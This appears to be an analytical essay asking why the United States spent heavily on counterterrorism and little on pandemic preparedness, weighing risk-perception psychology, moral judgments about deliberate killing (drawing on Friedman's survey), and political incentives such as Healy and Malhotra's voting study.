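Stern and Wiener also report two estimates of the war's costs and benefits. Before the invasion, Steven Davis and colleagues predicted a large net gain, partly because they expected the removal of Saddam Hussein to save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. A 2005 study by Wallsten and Kosec used the lower figure and still put the costs so far at $428 billion, against $116 billion in costs avoided. Neither study estimated how much the war might increase terrorism. Many specialists had warned that occupying a Muslim country would help al-Qaeda recruit, and they were largely right. Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and by 2014 American forces were back in the country to fight it.

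Stern and Wiener accept that a low probability of weapons in Iraq might have justified an invasion if officials had good reason to expect a cheap war with few side effects, but they doubt that anyone did the analysis. It's also uncertain how much the doctrine influenced the decision to invade. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the danger from Iraqi weapons was too remote to explain the war, and believed that the hope of spreading democracy explained it better. Iraq is therefore stronger evidence of what a large precaution can cost than of what Cheney was thinking.

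### A rule for some one percent risks

If Cheney's rule had governed policy, the obvious country to worry about after the campfire meeting would have been Pakistan. It had nuclear weapons, and the scientists were Pakistani. Instead, the United States made Pakistan a partner against al-Qaeda and invaded Iraq. The lawyer and commentator Glenn Greenwald argued on his blog in 2006 that the main problem was less the doctrine than the "arbitrary and haphazard" way the administration had applied it.

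The Bush administration never applied the one percent doctrine to pandemics, although Bush was paying attention to avian influenza by 2005. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is about one percent a year, or nearly one in ten over a decade. Their estimate is for the disaster itself, whereas Cheney's one percent was only the chance of a step towards one.

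On the proportionate reading, a one percent annual chance of losing a million Americans, roughly the toll of COVID-19, is an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year. At Stern and Wiener's value per life, that comes to $65 billion, twice the figure for the terrorist attack they consider. On the literal reading, the government should have been building vaccine factories as though the outbreak were due within months. Maximin also favors preparing, because the worst case is catastrophic and the precautions are cheap. Preparedness has its own dangers, such as accidents in laboratories that study lethal viruses, but spare factories and stocks of masks create few.

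## First explanation: people misjudge the two risks

Cheney's rule told officials to disregard probability. Many psychologists and legal scholars think ordinary people also do this when a danger frightens them, and that democratic governments then pay for what frightened voters want. On this view, Americans fear terrorism far more than its death toll warrants and, except during a pandemic, fear pandemics far less than theirs warrants. Government spending on each risk reflects how much voters fear it.

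Officials may go along with voters, or they may share voters' habits of mind. Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow for both, and they cite arsenic in drinking water as one case where public alarm changed the law. Just before it left office, the Clinton administration tightened the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration immediately suspended the new limit, then restored it after a public outcry. By one estimate, meeting it cost households less than a dollar a year in the largest water districts and $163 a year in some of the smallest. A limit based on costs and benefits would have been stricter for big cities than for small towns, but the law sets one limit for everybody.

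### Dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey of members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Respondents rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, and the other, which the researchers called unknown risk, covered dangers that are new, delayed in their effects or poorly understood.

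*Rating the Risks*, an early report by Slovic and colleagues, compared such judgments with estimates of yearly deaths, which were available for 25 of the activities. Experts' ratings matched the deaths so closely that they seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. Laypeople's ratings matched the deaths only moderately. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own guesses at the deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one, predicted laypeople's risk ratings almost perfectly.

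The gap was widest for nuclear power. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and put the odds against it in the coming year at about two million to one. The respondents were probably wrong about reactors, but they were sensible to think about disastrous years. An expert who equated risk with deaths in a typical year would conclude that pandemics are almost harmless.

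The pattern has lasted. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online with 75 Americans in 2013, and the participants' ranking of the 30 risks correlated at 0.83 with the original. Nuclear power scored highest for dread, at 5.3 out of 7, while motor vehicles, which kill far more people, scored 2.6. Dread also had more influence on the judgments than in 1978. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) surveyed 382 people about 24 activities, including new concerns such as global warming and fake news. They found the same two dimensions in the averaged ratings but only modest support for them in individual answers. Dread is therefore a better guide to how a population ranks risks than to how any one person does.

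The original list included neither terrorism nor pandemics. Terrorism would surely score high on dread, but a pandemic shares many of its qualities, since it is involuntary, hard to control and able to kill huge numbers of people. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that later surveys repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed. A pandemic would score higher on that than almost anything else. So dread may explain why governments react strongly to terrorism, but it doesn't obviously explain why they react weakly to pandemics.

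### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In *Availability* (1973), they played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People who tried to recall the names remembered, on average, about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. Tversky and Kahneman asked 99 other listeners whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

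Terrorist attacks are more memorable than most causes of death because they are filmed, the public sees the victims' names and faces, and television repeats the pictures every anniversary. In one experiment that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against every cause of death, although the broader policy also covered terrorism. The word "terrorism" probably brought a picture to mind that "all causes" did not.

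Vivid examples can affect policy for decades. In March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked radioactive coolant. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, reached cinemas the same month. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that the reaction to the accident stopped the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more harm to health. They probably overstate the accident's effect, because rising costs had already discouraged utilities from ordering reactors.

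### Ignoring the odds

The availability heuristic makes a danger seem more likely than it is, whereas probability neglect can affect even people who know the odds. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argued that strong emotion causes probability neglect and that terrorists exploit this.

In a much-cited experiment, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for the small chance and $18 for the large one. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the median payment by less than 50 percent.

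Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a version with a realistic policy question. They asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others. Half of the descriptions simply mentioned cancer, and half called it "very gruesome and intensely painful". These were the average answers:

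| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

The gruesome description hardly changed what students would pay to remove the larger risk, but it more than tripled what they would pay to remove the smaller one. At $212 each, a million people would spend $212 million to prevent one case of cancer, about 33 times the value Mueller and Stewart put on a life. If voters think about terrorism this way, making an attack ten times less likely would barely reduce what they want the government to spend on preventing one.

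The experiment's design exaggerates the result. Students chose from a list of amounts, and the smallest above zero was $25, so nobody could offer a dollar or two for a one-in-a-million risk. But this limit applied to both descriptions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students how much they would have to be paid to accept an electric shock. For a shock that day, the median answer was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening. The averages were $1,283 for the certain shock and $661 for the unlikely one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 12 students had considered the certain shock, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

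This research has not replicated well in larger samples. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's studies, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The kiss was preferred by 70 percent of those who imagined a 1 percent chance of getting their choice, but by only 35 percent of those who imagined getting it for certain. This suggested that probability matters less for emotional outcomes. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found 47 percent for the unlikely kiss and 51 percent for the certain one, a small difference in the opposite direction.

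That failure doesn't directly refute the shock experiment, since a kiss is pleasant and fear may work differently. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the paper. The experimental evidence that frightened people neglect probability therefore comes largely from small studies, most of them about imaginary choices. I put much less weight on it than on the dread surveys.

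### Anger at whoever is responsible

People also react more strongly to a risk that somebody has imposed on them. In a 1998 experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein report, some people considered radiation from nuclear waste and others considered radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Although the health risks were the same, people saw the waste as much more threatening and were much more willing to act against it. They reacted the same way to the waste whether its risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, but that difference did affect their reaction to radon. Sandman and colleagues estimated that outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When they explained the risks to people by comparing them with ordinary ones, outrage still had about the effect of a 2,000-fold difference.

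Terrorism resembles the nuclear waste in this experiment, but with a more hateful culprit, while a natural pandemic resembles radon, because nobody put the virus there. This mechanism separates the two threats most clearly, and it depends on whether people can attribute the harm to someone.

This reaction may not be a mistake, however. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that people might want compensation for the outrage as well as the danger. Someone who reasons this way can judge the probability correctly and still object to being wronged, and so want the government to prevent the wrong as well as the deaths.

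### Deaths on the road

After the attacks of September 2001, fear of flying led many Americans to drive instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died than usual, which is more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes. In a 2006 follow-up, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, he estimated that there were about 1,500 extra road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks.

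The estimates assume that the extra deaths came from people avoiding planes. But Jenny Su and colleagues found in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009) that the rise was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, where impaired driving also increased, so stress could account for some of the deaths. Either way, fear seems to have killed people. Some of the early caution was reasonable, because in October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings were coming, but it became harder to defend as the months passed without one.

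### Terrorism and climate change

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Sunstein also asked why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but done very little about climate change, another catastrophic risk. By then, the Iraq war alone had cost the country more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases.

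He concluded that dread and the other qualities in Slovic's surveys do little to explain the difference. Like terrorism, climate change is involuntary, potentially catastrophic and beyond any individual's control, so the surveys would lead us to expect strong reactions to both. The same is true of pandemics.

Sunstein's own explanation is that Americans roughly weigh the costs and benefits in their heads. They expect action against terrorism to protect them soon at an acceptable cost, and action on climate change to cost them money now and mostly help other people later. They are partly right, because cuts in American emissions benefit the whole world and take decades to have much effect.

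Sunstein thinks four things distort how Americans weigh the risks of terrorism and climate change. The September 11 attacks made terrorism easy to picture, while few Americans could picture a disaster they were sure climate change had caused. Probability neglect, the tendency to ignore how unlikely a bad outcome is, inflated the response to terrorism. Outrage inflated it further, because al-Qaeda was a clear enemy and climate change has no such enemy. The fourth is myopia, a tendency to give too little weight to the future.

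His account implies that Americans would support strong action on climate change only if it became cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a striking disaster, convinced them that they had much to gain soon.

### Why the fear of pandemics fades

The same distortions could explain why countries neglect pandemics between outbreaks. If a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, as Glennerster and colleagues estimate, the chance of living through 30 years without one is 74 percent. Most people who judge by their own experience will therefore think the risk is close to zero. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call this "unavailability bias", and it leads people to do too little about dangers they can't recall an example of. Nobody is to blame for a virus that hasn't appeared yet, so outrage doesn't move people to act either. Myopia adds to the neglect, because the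 state has to pay for vaccine factories now and may not need them for decades.

Expected benefits matter too. Pandemic preparedness, like climate policy, would mostly save people in poorer countries. But a pandemic kills within months of arriving, and preparing for one costs far less than replacing a country's energy system, so Sunstein's rough calculation should favour preparedness more than it favours cutting emissions.

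COVID-19 was a good test of this explanation, and the result counts against it. Every adult in the country had a vivid memory of a pandemic, and preparing for the next one is cheap. Both of Sunstein's conditions for action seemed to hold, yet funding for preparedness stayed flat.

A defender of the view could reply that people regard COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event that is now behind them, or that the quarrels over vaccines and closures left many of them doubting that preparation works. Some evidence supports the idea that bad feelings would have this effect. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated an experiment in which people who read that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and found the same strong relationship across three technologies. People who came to dislike vaccines during the pandemic may now underrate the benefit of stockpiling them. These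 replies are plausible, but anyone reasoning from availability alone in 2020 would have predicted that the country would prepare too eagerly.

### From fear to budgets

Excessive public fear of terrorism would explain overspending only if frightened people wanted the government to act and officials agreed.

The surveys cast some doubt on the first step. Participants in both the 1978 and 2013 surveys said how much safer each activity would have to become for its risk to be acceptable, and the instructions told them that an unacceptable risk called for serious action, such as legislation. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the riskiest, but on average judged that risk acceptable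 as it was. The 2013 sample was small, but it gives no support to the assumption that people demand action in proportion to their fear. People also rank causes of death by their yearly toll fairly accurately, so ignorance of the numbers can't be the whole explanation.

Officials sometimes try to correct the public and fail. After residents of Love Canal, in New York State, learned in the late 1970s that they lived beside a chemical dump, the local health department publicised studies that had found little evidence of harm. One mother of three sick children cried when she saw the figures, because she took them as proof that the dump had made her children ill. Congress later passed a law to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country, with little attention to how likely the sites were to hurt anyone.

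Officials might also have a good reason to spend money on fears they don't share. Fear is unpleasant and, as Gigerenzer's figures suggest, leads people to do dangerous things, so calming it is a benefit. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police, who catch fewer criminals than patrol cars but reassure everyone who hears the horses. On this reasoning, a government could rationally spend more on counterterrorism than the deaths alone would justify. It would still have to show that the measures reassure people, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that some frighten them instead, as a police officer posted at a college door might by reminding students of shootings.

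Public fear most convincingly explains what governments do in the months after an attack or an outbreak, when it is strong and widespread. It explains much less of the following years, when homeland security spending held up and preparedness grants shrank. Zeckhauser and Sunstein themselves say that excessive action becomes more likely when officials can claim credit for acting or would face blame for doing nothing, and those incentives can last long after voters stop being afraid.

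## Second explanation: deliberate killing is judged worse

Voters can know that terrorism kills very few Americans and still want the government to fight it hard. They may think that murder wrongs its victims in a way that infection does not, or that protecting people from attack is what governments are for. On this view, most complaints about counterterrorism budgets come from people who count every death equally, and voters who disagree have not misjudged anything.

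Showing voters the death tolls should change their minds about counterterrorism spending if they support it because they overestimate the danger, but it will make little difference if they support it because they find terrorism especially wrong.

### What Americans know and what they want

The best evidence comes from *Priorities for Preventive Action*, for which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 3,000 American adults online in the summer of 2017. His list of 100 risks to life consisted of 69 that killed about 1,000 Americans or more in 2015 and 31 natural disasters and possible catastrophes, from earthquakes to artificial intelligence.

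Friedman showed people random pairs of risks and asked them to pick one from each pair. Depending on the question, they picked the risk that had killed more Americans in the past year, had done more harm, was more unfair to the people it harmed, or was more the federal government's responsibility to reduce. For other questions, they picked the risk that would do more harm in a particularly disastrous year, was more likely to get worse, or worried them more. They also chose which risk the government should spend more on in total and which should get an extra $1 billion. Each person made 60 choices, in four batches of 15. A risk's score on a question is the share of its comparisons that it won, so a score of 0.8 means people picked it four times out of five.

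People knew a good deal about what kills Americans. A risk's score for deaths correlated at 0.82 with its actual death toll on a logarithmic scale. They picked the deadlier of two risks 72 percent of the time, and air pollution was the only risk they misjudged more often than not.

They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, close to tornadoes and bicycle accidents, but third for how much the government should spend, behind only cancer and heart disease. They ranked car accidents fifth for deaths and 48th for spending. So people who knew that cars kill far more Americans than terrorists do still wanted the government to spend more on preventing terrorism than on preventing car accidents.

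They were less accurate about terrorism than about most risks, choosing correctly 65 percent of the time. Terrorists killed 31 people in the United States in 2015, while bicycle accidents killed about 1,000, so treating the two as equally deadly exaggerates deaths from terrorism roughly thirtyfold. But car accidents killed about 640 times as many people as terrorism that year, so even a thirtyfold error can't explain why people put terrorism so far ahead of road safety.

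Friedman then tested which answers best predicted what people wanted the government to spend money on, holding the other answers constant. A risk that scored 0.1 higher than another for unfairness to its victims scored about 0.041 higher for spending. The same difference in government responsibility predicted a spending difference of 0.034, and the same difference in harm predicted a spending difference of only 0.011, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Harm was a weak predictor in all fifteen subgroups Friedman examined, including Republicans, Democrats, and people with and without a college degree.

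### Two kinds of epidemic

The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* lists every risk's rank and score. It treats biological terrorism and pandemics as separate risks, so readers can compare epidemics started deliberately with those that were not.

| Rank out of 100 (score) | Terrorism | Biological terrorism | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending priority | 3rd (0.80) | 14th (0.68) | 37th (0.59) |
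| Priority for an extra $1 billion | 7th (0.75) | 9th (0.72) | 35th (0.59) |
| Unfairness to victims | 2nd (0.84) | 9th (0.73) | 15th (0.66) |
| Government responsibility | 2nd (0.85) | 5th (0.83) | 19th (0.69) |
| Harm in a disastrous year | 12th (0.69) | 9th (0.70) | 22nd (0.65) |
| Likely to get worse | 1st (0.84) | 8th (0.74) | 37th (0.57) |
| Harm last year | 58th (0.48) | 86th (0.30) | 88th (0.29) |

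People thought biological terrorism and pandemics had done almost exactly the same amount of harm, yet they put biological terrorism 23 places higher for spending. One of Friedman's models, which uses three of the scores, shows where the difference comes from:

spending priority = 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × government responsibility − 0.066

With the scores in the table, the formula gives 0.79 for terrorism, 0.68 for biological terrorism and 0.59 for pandemics, all within 0.01 of the actual results. Of the 0.09 gap between biological terrorism and pandemics, about 0.05 reflects a belief that stopping attackers is the state's job (government responsibility), and about 0.03 reflects a belief that the victims of an attack suffer a greater injustice (unfairness).

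Friedman also asked another 500 people to explain their choices. They gave deliberate harm as the main reason for only 10 percent of their judgments about unfairness, compared with 21 percent for victims' lack of control over their exposure. The 10 percent figure understates how much intent matters, because only about a dozen of the 100 risks involve deliberate violence, so roughly three-quarters of random pairs would have contained none. Still, people ranked cancer third for unfairness and birth defects fifth, though nobody inflicts either one. Whether the victims could have avoided the harm seems to matter most, and victims of a pandemic usually can't avoid it.

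### Does the state owe more protection against attack?

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people accept a government mainly for protection from one another. They give up most of their right to use force, and the state owes them protection in return. On this argument, a state breaks the agreement that justifies its power if it lets enemies murder its citizens, but only fails to help them if it doesn't stop an epidemic, because the agreement doesn't cover viruses.

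Terrorism also does a kind of harm that disease does not. Terrorists kill some people to frighten the rest, usually to force a political change they couldn't win by persuasion. A government that prevents an attack therefore protects its citizens' ability to govern themselves as well as their lives. In ordinary moral thinking, the state can also owe some people more than others. Friedman's example is soldiers. Most voters presumably think the government has a special duty to protect them, although they volunteer and few die in combat.

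Critics can accept that murder is worse than an accident and still deny that states should spend more to prevent it. The extra wrong gives the killer a reason not to kill, but it is less clear that it gives a rescuer a reason to save one person rather than another. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either one swimmer whom an enemy pushed into the sea or two who slipped. Most people would want her to save the two. If only one had slipped, she might reasonably choose the swimmer who was pushed. Defenders of the special duty can reply that a state, unlike a lifeguard, also has to enforce people's rights and deter future attackers. That is a good reason to spend something extra, but it doesn't settle how much.

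Hobbes's bargain can also cover epidemics. People can't track a new virus or build a vaccine factory on their own, any more than they can fight off an army, and port cities were quarantining ships centuries before most of them had a police force. Friedman cites pandemic disease as a risk that voters may think the government has a special duty to reduce, because it affects the whole of society. The people he surveyed partly agreed, ranking pandemics 19th for government responsibility, ahead of prescription drug overdoses and well ahead of cancer.

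### How much more would a terrorism death have to count?

Economists have tried to measure the extra weight that people give to terrorism. Viscusi asked 1,108 Americans to choose between pairs of policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths from terrorism, natural disasters or traffic accidents. He began the terrorism questions by reminding people how many had died on 11 September. Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, but only about as highly as preventing a traffic death.

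The equal values people place on preventing terrorism and traffic deaths count against the view that deliberate killing is judged much worse, since almost no traffic deaths are deliberate. One reply is that most people run a far greater personal risk on the road, so valuing the two equally means giving some extra weight to terrorism. The lower value for natural disasters may also have little to do with terrorism. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Viscusi found that sympathy for disaster victims weakens when people think the victims took more risk because they expected help afterwards. Someone who builds on a flood plain may have done this, but most people who catch influenza have not, so the ratio between the values for terrorism and natural disasters may not apply to pandemics.

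The US government doesn't assume a large premium either. Like Fan and colleagues, agencies value lives by what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $60 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) recommended a value of $6.5 million for homeland security rules, based on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Other agencies' values ranged from about $5 million to $8 million.

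Robinson and colleagues then reviewed 15 studies of whether people pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded or hard to estimate. They concluded that preventing a death from terrorism might deserve up to twice the usual value, though some studies found no difference. In one British study, 145 participants gave a murder at most 1.9 times the weight of a pedestrian's accidental death, but gave a death in a rail accident 8.7 times the weight. A Japanese study found that people valued preventing a death from a nuclear power disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from the ordinary running of fossil fuel plants. Robinson and colleagues set aside the figures of 8.7 and 60 because participants had probably ignored how unlikely the disasters were (probability neglect). None of the 15 studies compared terrorism with a pandemic.

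Doubling the value of a life does make a difference to individual rules. The Department of Homeland Security often judges its rules by break-even analysis, which estimates how many attacks a rule must prevent to be worth its cost. For a rule on the documents that people need to enter the country by land, deaths made up 52 to 66 percent of the damage that the department expected from attacks. Doubling the value of a life would reduce the number of attacks that the rule had to prevent by about 34 to 40 percent.

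Giving more weight to deliberate killing makes much less difference to the whole budget. Viscusi estimates in Bet On It that there are 50 terrorism deaths a year. Without the spending added since 2001, there would be 500, if that spending removes as much of the risk as Mueller and Stewart assume. The expected toll of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 10,000 American deaths a year, 20 times as many. Yet homeland security gets about five times as much money as health security. If spending should be proportional to expected deaths, each terrorism death would have to count as much as 100 pandemic deaths to justify that split. The calculation leaves out damage to property and assumes that a dollar achieves as much against either threat. But even if the necessary weight is ten times smaller, it is still five times the largest that Robinson and colleagues thought plausible.

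A later survey, *Risk-Risk Tradeoffs for Mass Shootings and International Terrorism* (2021), asked people to choose between preventing deaths from these two kinds of deliberate killing. According to a Newswise summary, they consistently gave more weight to mass shootings, even when they believed that international terrorism was the greater risk. So people don't judge all deliberate killing alike, and they aren't always most concerned about foreign enemies. Yet the United States has not created anything comparable to the Department of Homeland Security to prevent mass shootings.

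### Last year's deaths and the next disaster

Friedman's strongest evidence against misperception is that people ranked causes of death accurately. But he asked about deaths in the previous year, when pandemics had killed nobody. Respondents ranked pandemics 82nd, which was roughly right for that year but doesn't show whether they understood the danger. Ranked by expected deaths, at 10,000 a year, pandemics would have been about 30th on the list, level with drunk driving.

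People's answers about the future were much worse. Of 100 risks, they ranked terrorism the most likely to get worse and pandemics 37th, less than three years before COVID-19. When asked which risks would do the most harm in a particularly disastrous year, they ranked heart disease first and cancer third, although neither varies much from year to year. They ranked influenza and pneumonia seventh and pandemics 22nd, even though a disastrous year for influenza is a pandemic. They seem to have thought of what already kills a lot of Americans, which is a poor way to judge a heavy-tailed risk.

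Friedman expects this to matter little, because risks differ so much in size that a rare disaster seldom changes their order. He points out that cancer kills about as many Americans each year as the number of American soldiers killed in all of the country's foreign wars. He is right that even the expected toll of pandemics is tiny beside cancer's. But the relevant comparison here is with terrorism, and the expected toll of pandemics is many times larger.

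Friedman's statistics also allow fear a larger role than his conclusion suggests. Worry correlated with spending priority at 0.84, slightly more strongly than unfairness did. Worry, unfairness and the potential for disaster were so closely correlated that 100 risks are too few to separate their effects reliably. When Friedman analysed 39,810 individual answers about spending, the potential for disaster did help to predict them, with about half the effect of unfairness.

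The results are correlational, as Friedman says, so people may first decide what they want the government to spend money on and then find reasons for it. They may also think that stopping terrorists is the government's responsibility because they have watched it try since 2001. Some answers don't fit these explanations. People ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending. They ranked hurricanes 96th for responsibility, although the federal government has a well-known agency that responds to them.

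The moral explanation accounts for why counterterrorism spending lasted, which fear does not. People can think that terrorism is unfair, and that the state should stop it, even without a recent attack. Concern about pandemics depends more on the harm they have just done. If a pandemic in progress scored as high for harm as cancer did, and nothing else changed, Friedman's three-score formula would raise pandemics from 37th to about sixth for spending. His fuller model, in which harm counts for less, would put them about 22nd. Once the deaths stopped, they would fall back to 37th. This would look like panic and neglect, even though nobody had forgotten anything. Repeating the survey now would show whether COVID-19 has changed people's views of how unfair pandemics are, or of the government's duty to prevent them.

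But voters' priorities are only a rough guide to budgets. Respondents ranked warfare 24th for spending, below diabetes and HIV/AIDS, while national security took 24 percent of the federal budget in 2016. They wanted more spent on pandemics than on car accidents or suicide. Their answers only rank the risks, so a government can't use them to decide whether to spend five times as much on one risk as on another.

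## Third explanation: governments follow political incentives

Voters' priorities may be a poor guide to budgets because officials gain or lose office, promotion and money according to what voters notice and whom voters blame, rather than everything voters want. If so, a government could overspend on terrorism and neglect pandemics even if every voter and every minister judged the two risks correctly.

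The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, wrote that the political incentives in counterterrorism "work only one way". If a politician backs expensive new measures and no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked. If an attack does follow, the country seems to need more of them. A politician who wants to spend less gets no credit for a year without attacks, and voters will blame her for any attack.

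Governments get no such credit for pandemic preparedness in years without an outbreak. Stockpiled masks don't prevent a pandemic from starting, so a year without one makes them look like a waste.

There is some evidence that the public assigns blame without considering how likely an event was. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma* (abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *Probability neglect*, 2011) asked people to set anti-terrorism budgets before an imagined attack and to assign blame after one. Stressing the likelihood of an attack changed how people set the budgets but not how much they blamed officials afterwards. An official who rightly gave a remote danger low priority could therefore still expect blame if it happened.

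### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the best-known study of how voters reward prevention, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year. Each year the federal government spent $3.05 billion on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control.

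Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the national mood at each election. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that a president started and finished within one term.

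Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences keep working after that cycle, so they added up all the future savings too. They assumed that the defences wear out by 6 percent a year and discounted later savings by 4 percent a year, which gave a total of about $15 for every dollar spent.

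The margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, and the estimate is an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would return less. Even the bottom of the range would repay the money within one cycle.

Preparedness for natural disasters, including flood protection, shrank as preparedness for terrorism grew. Over the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $1.41 per person on preparedness and $5 on relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 53 cents on preparedness and $68 on relief. When Healy and Malhotra included a large new programme of grants to fire departments, most of it related to terrorism, the 2004 preparedness figure rose to $3.55.

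Voters rewarded the president's party for relief paid to individuals, but not for shared relief such as money for clearing debris. So the results may reflect a preference for direct payments over public services more than a preference for cure over prevention. That would fit the response to COVID-19, when Congress sent payments to most households and the Treasury printed President Trump's name on the paper cheques. Malhotra has applied the study to pandemics, arguing in Good Authority that politicians gain little or nothing from preparing for crises because voters don't reward them for it.

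Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found strong support for prevention, even when the researchers reworded the questions or gave people arguments against it. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 percent of Americans in that research preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. A majority wanted more spent on prevention even if it meant higher taxes.

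Both findings could be right. People may favour flood defences and still never learn which president paid for theirs. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) found that opposition to preparedness came from a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Legislators may also misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. If so, the political incentive to favour relief is weaker than they believe.

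None of this explains counterterrorism, which is also prevention and also a public service. Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI risk, has pointed out that people commonly say both that institutions neglect prevention and that governments spend too much preventing terrorism, and explain both by deep institutional forces. He took this contradiction as a warning that such forces may be weaker, and more dependent on history, than they look. A common reply is that a human enemy turns prevention into war. Politicians can win votes by fighting terrorists whether or not the fighting reduces terrorism, but a flood or a virus gives them nobody to fight. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why voters would reward a fight that doesn't make them safer.

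### Defences that voters can see

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) offers such an account without assuming that voters are irrational. It models a government, voters and a terrorist group that can choose between several kinds of attack. The government can spend money both on measures that voters can see and that stop one kind of attack, such as airport screening, and on measures that voters can't see but that work against every kind, such as infiltrating the group. The model also assumes that the government's priorities differ somewhat from those of voters. For example, the government might prefer to spend some of the security money on other things.

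In a simple example with invented numbers, terrorists can attack planes, trains or stadiums, and without defences they kill 100 people a year. Airport scanners would use up the whole budget and stop every attack on a plane, but most of the terrorists would switch to trains and stadiums, and 90 people a year would still die. If the government spent the same money on informers and detectives, it would foil half of all plots, and 50 people a year would die.

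Voters can see the scanners but not the informers. If they re-elect the government whatever it does, it will spend the money elsewhere, and 100 people a year will die. If they demand scanners, 90 will die. Attacks are so rare that their number is mostly luck, so it is a poor way to judge the government. Voters therefore demand scanners, even though spending the same money on informers would save 40 more people a year.

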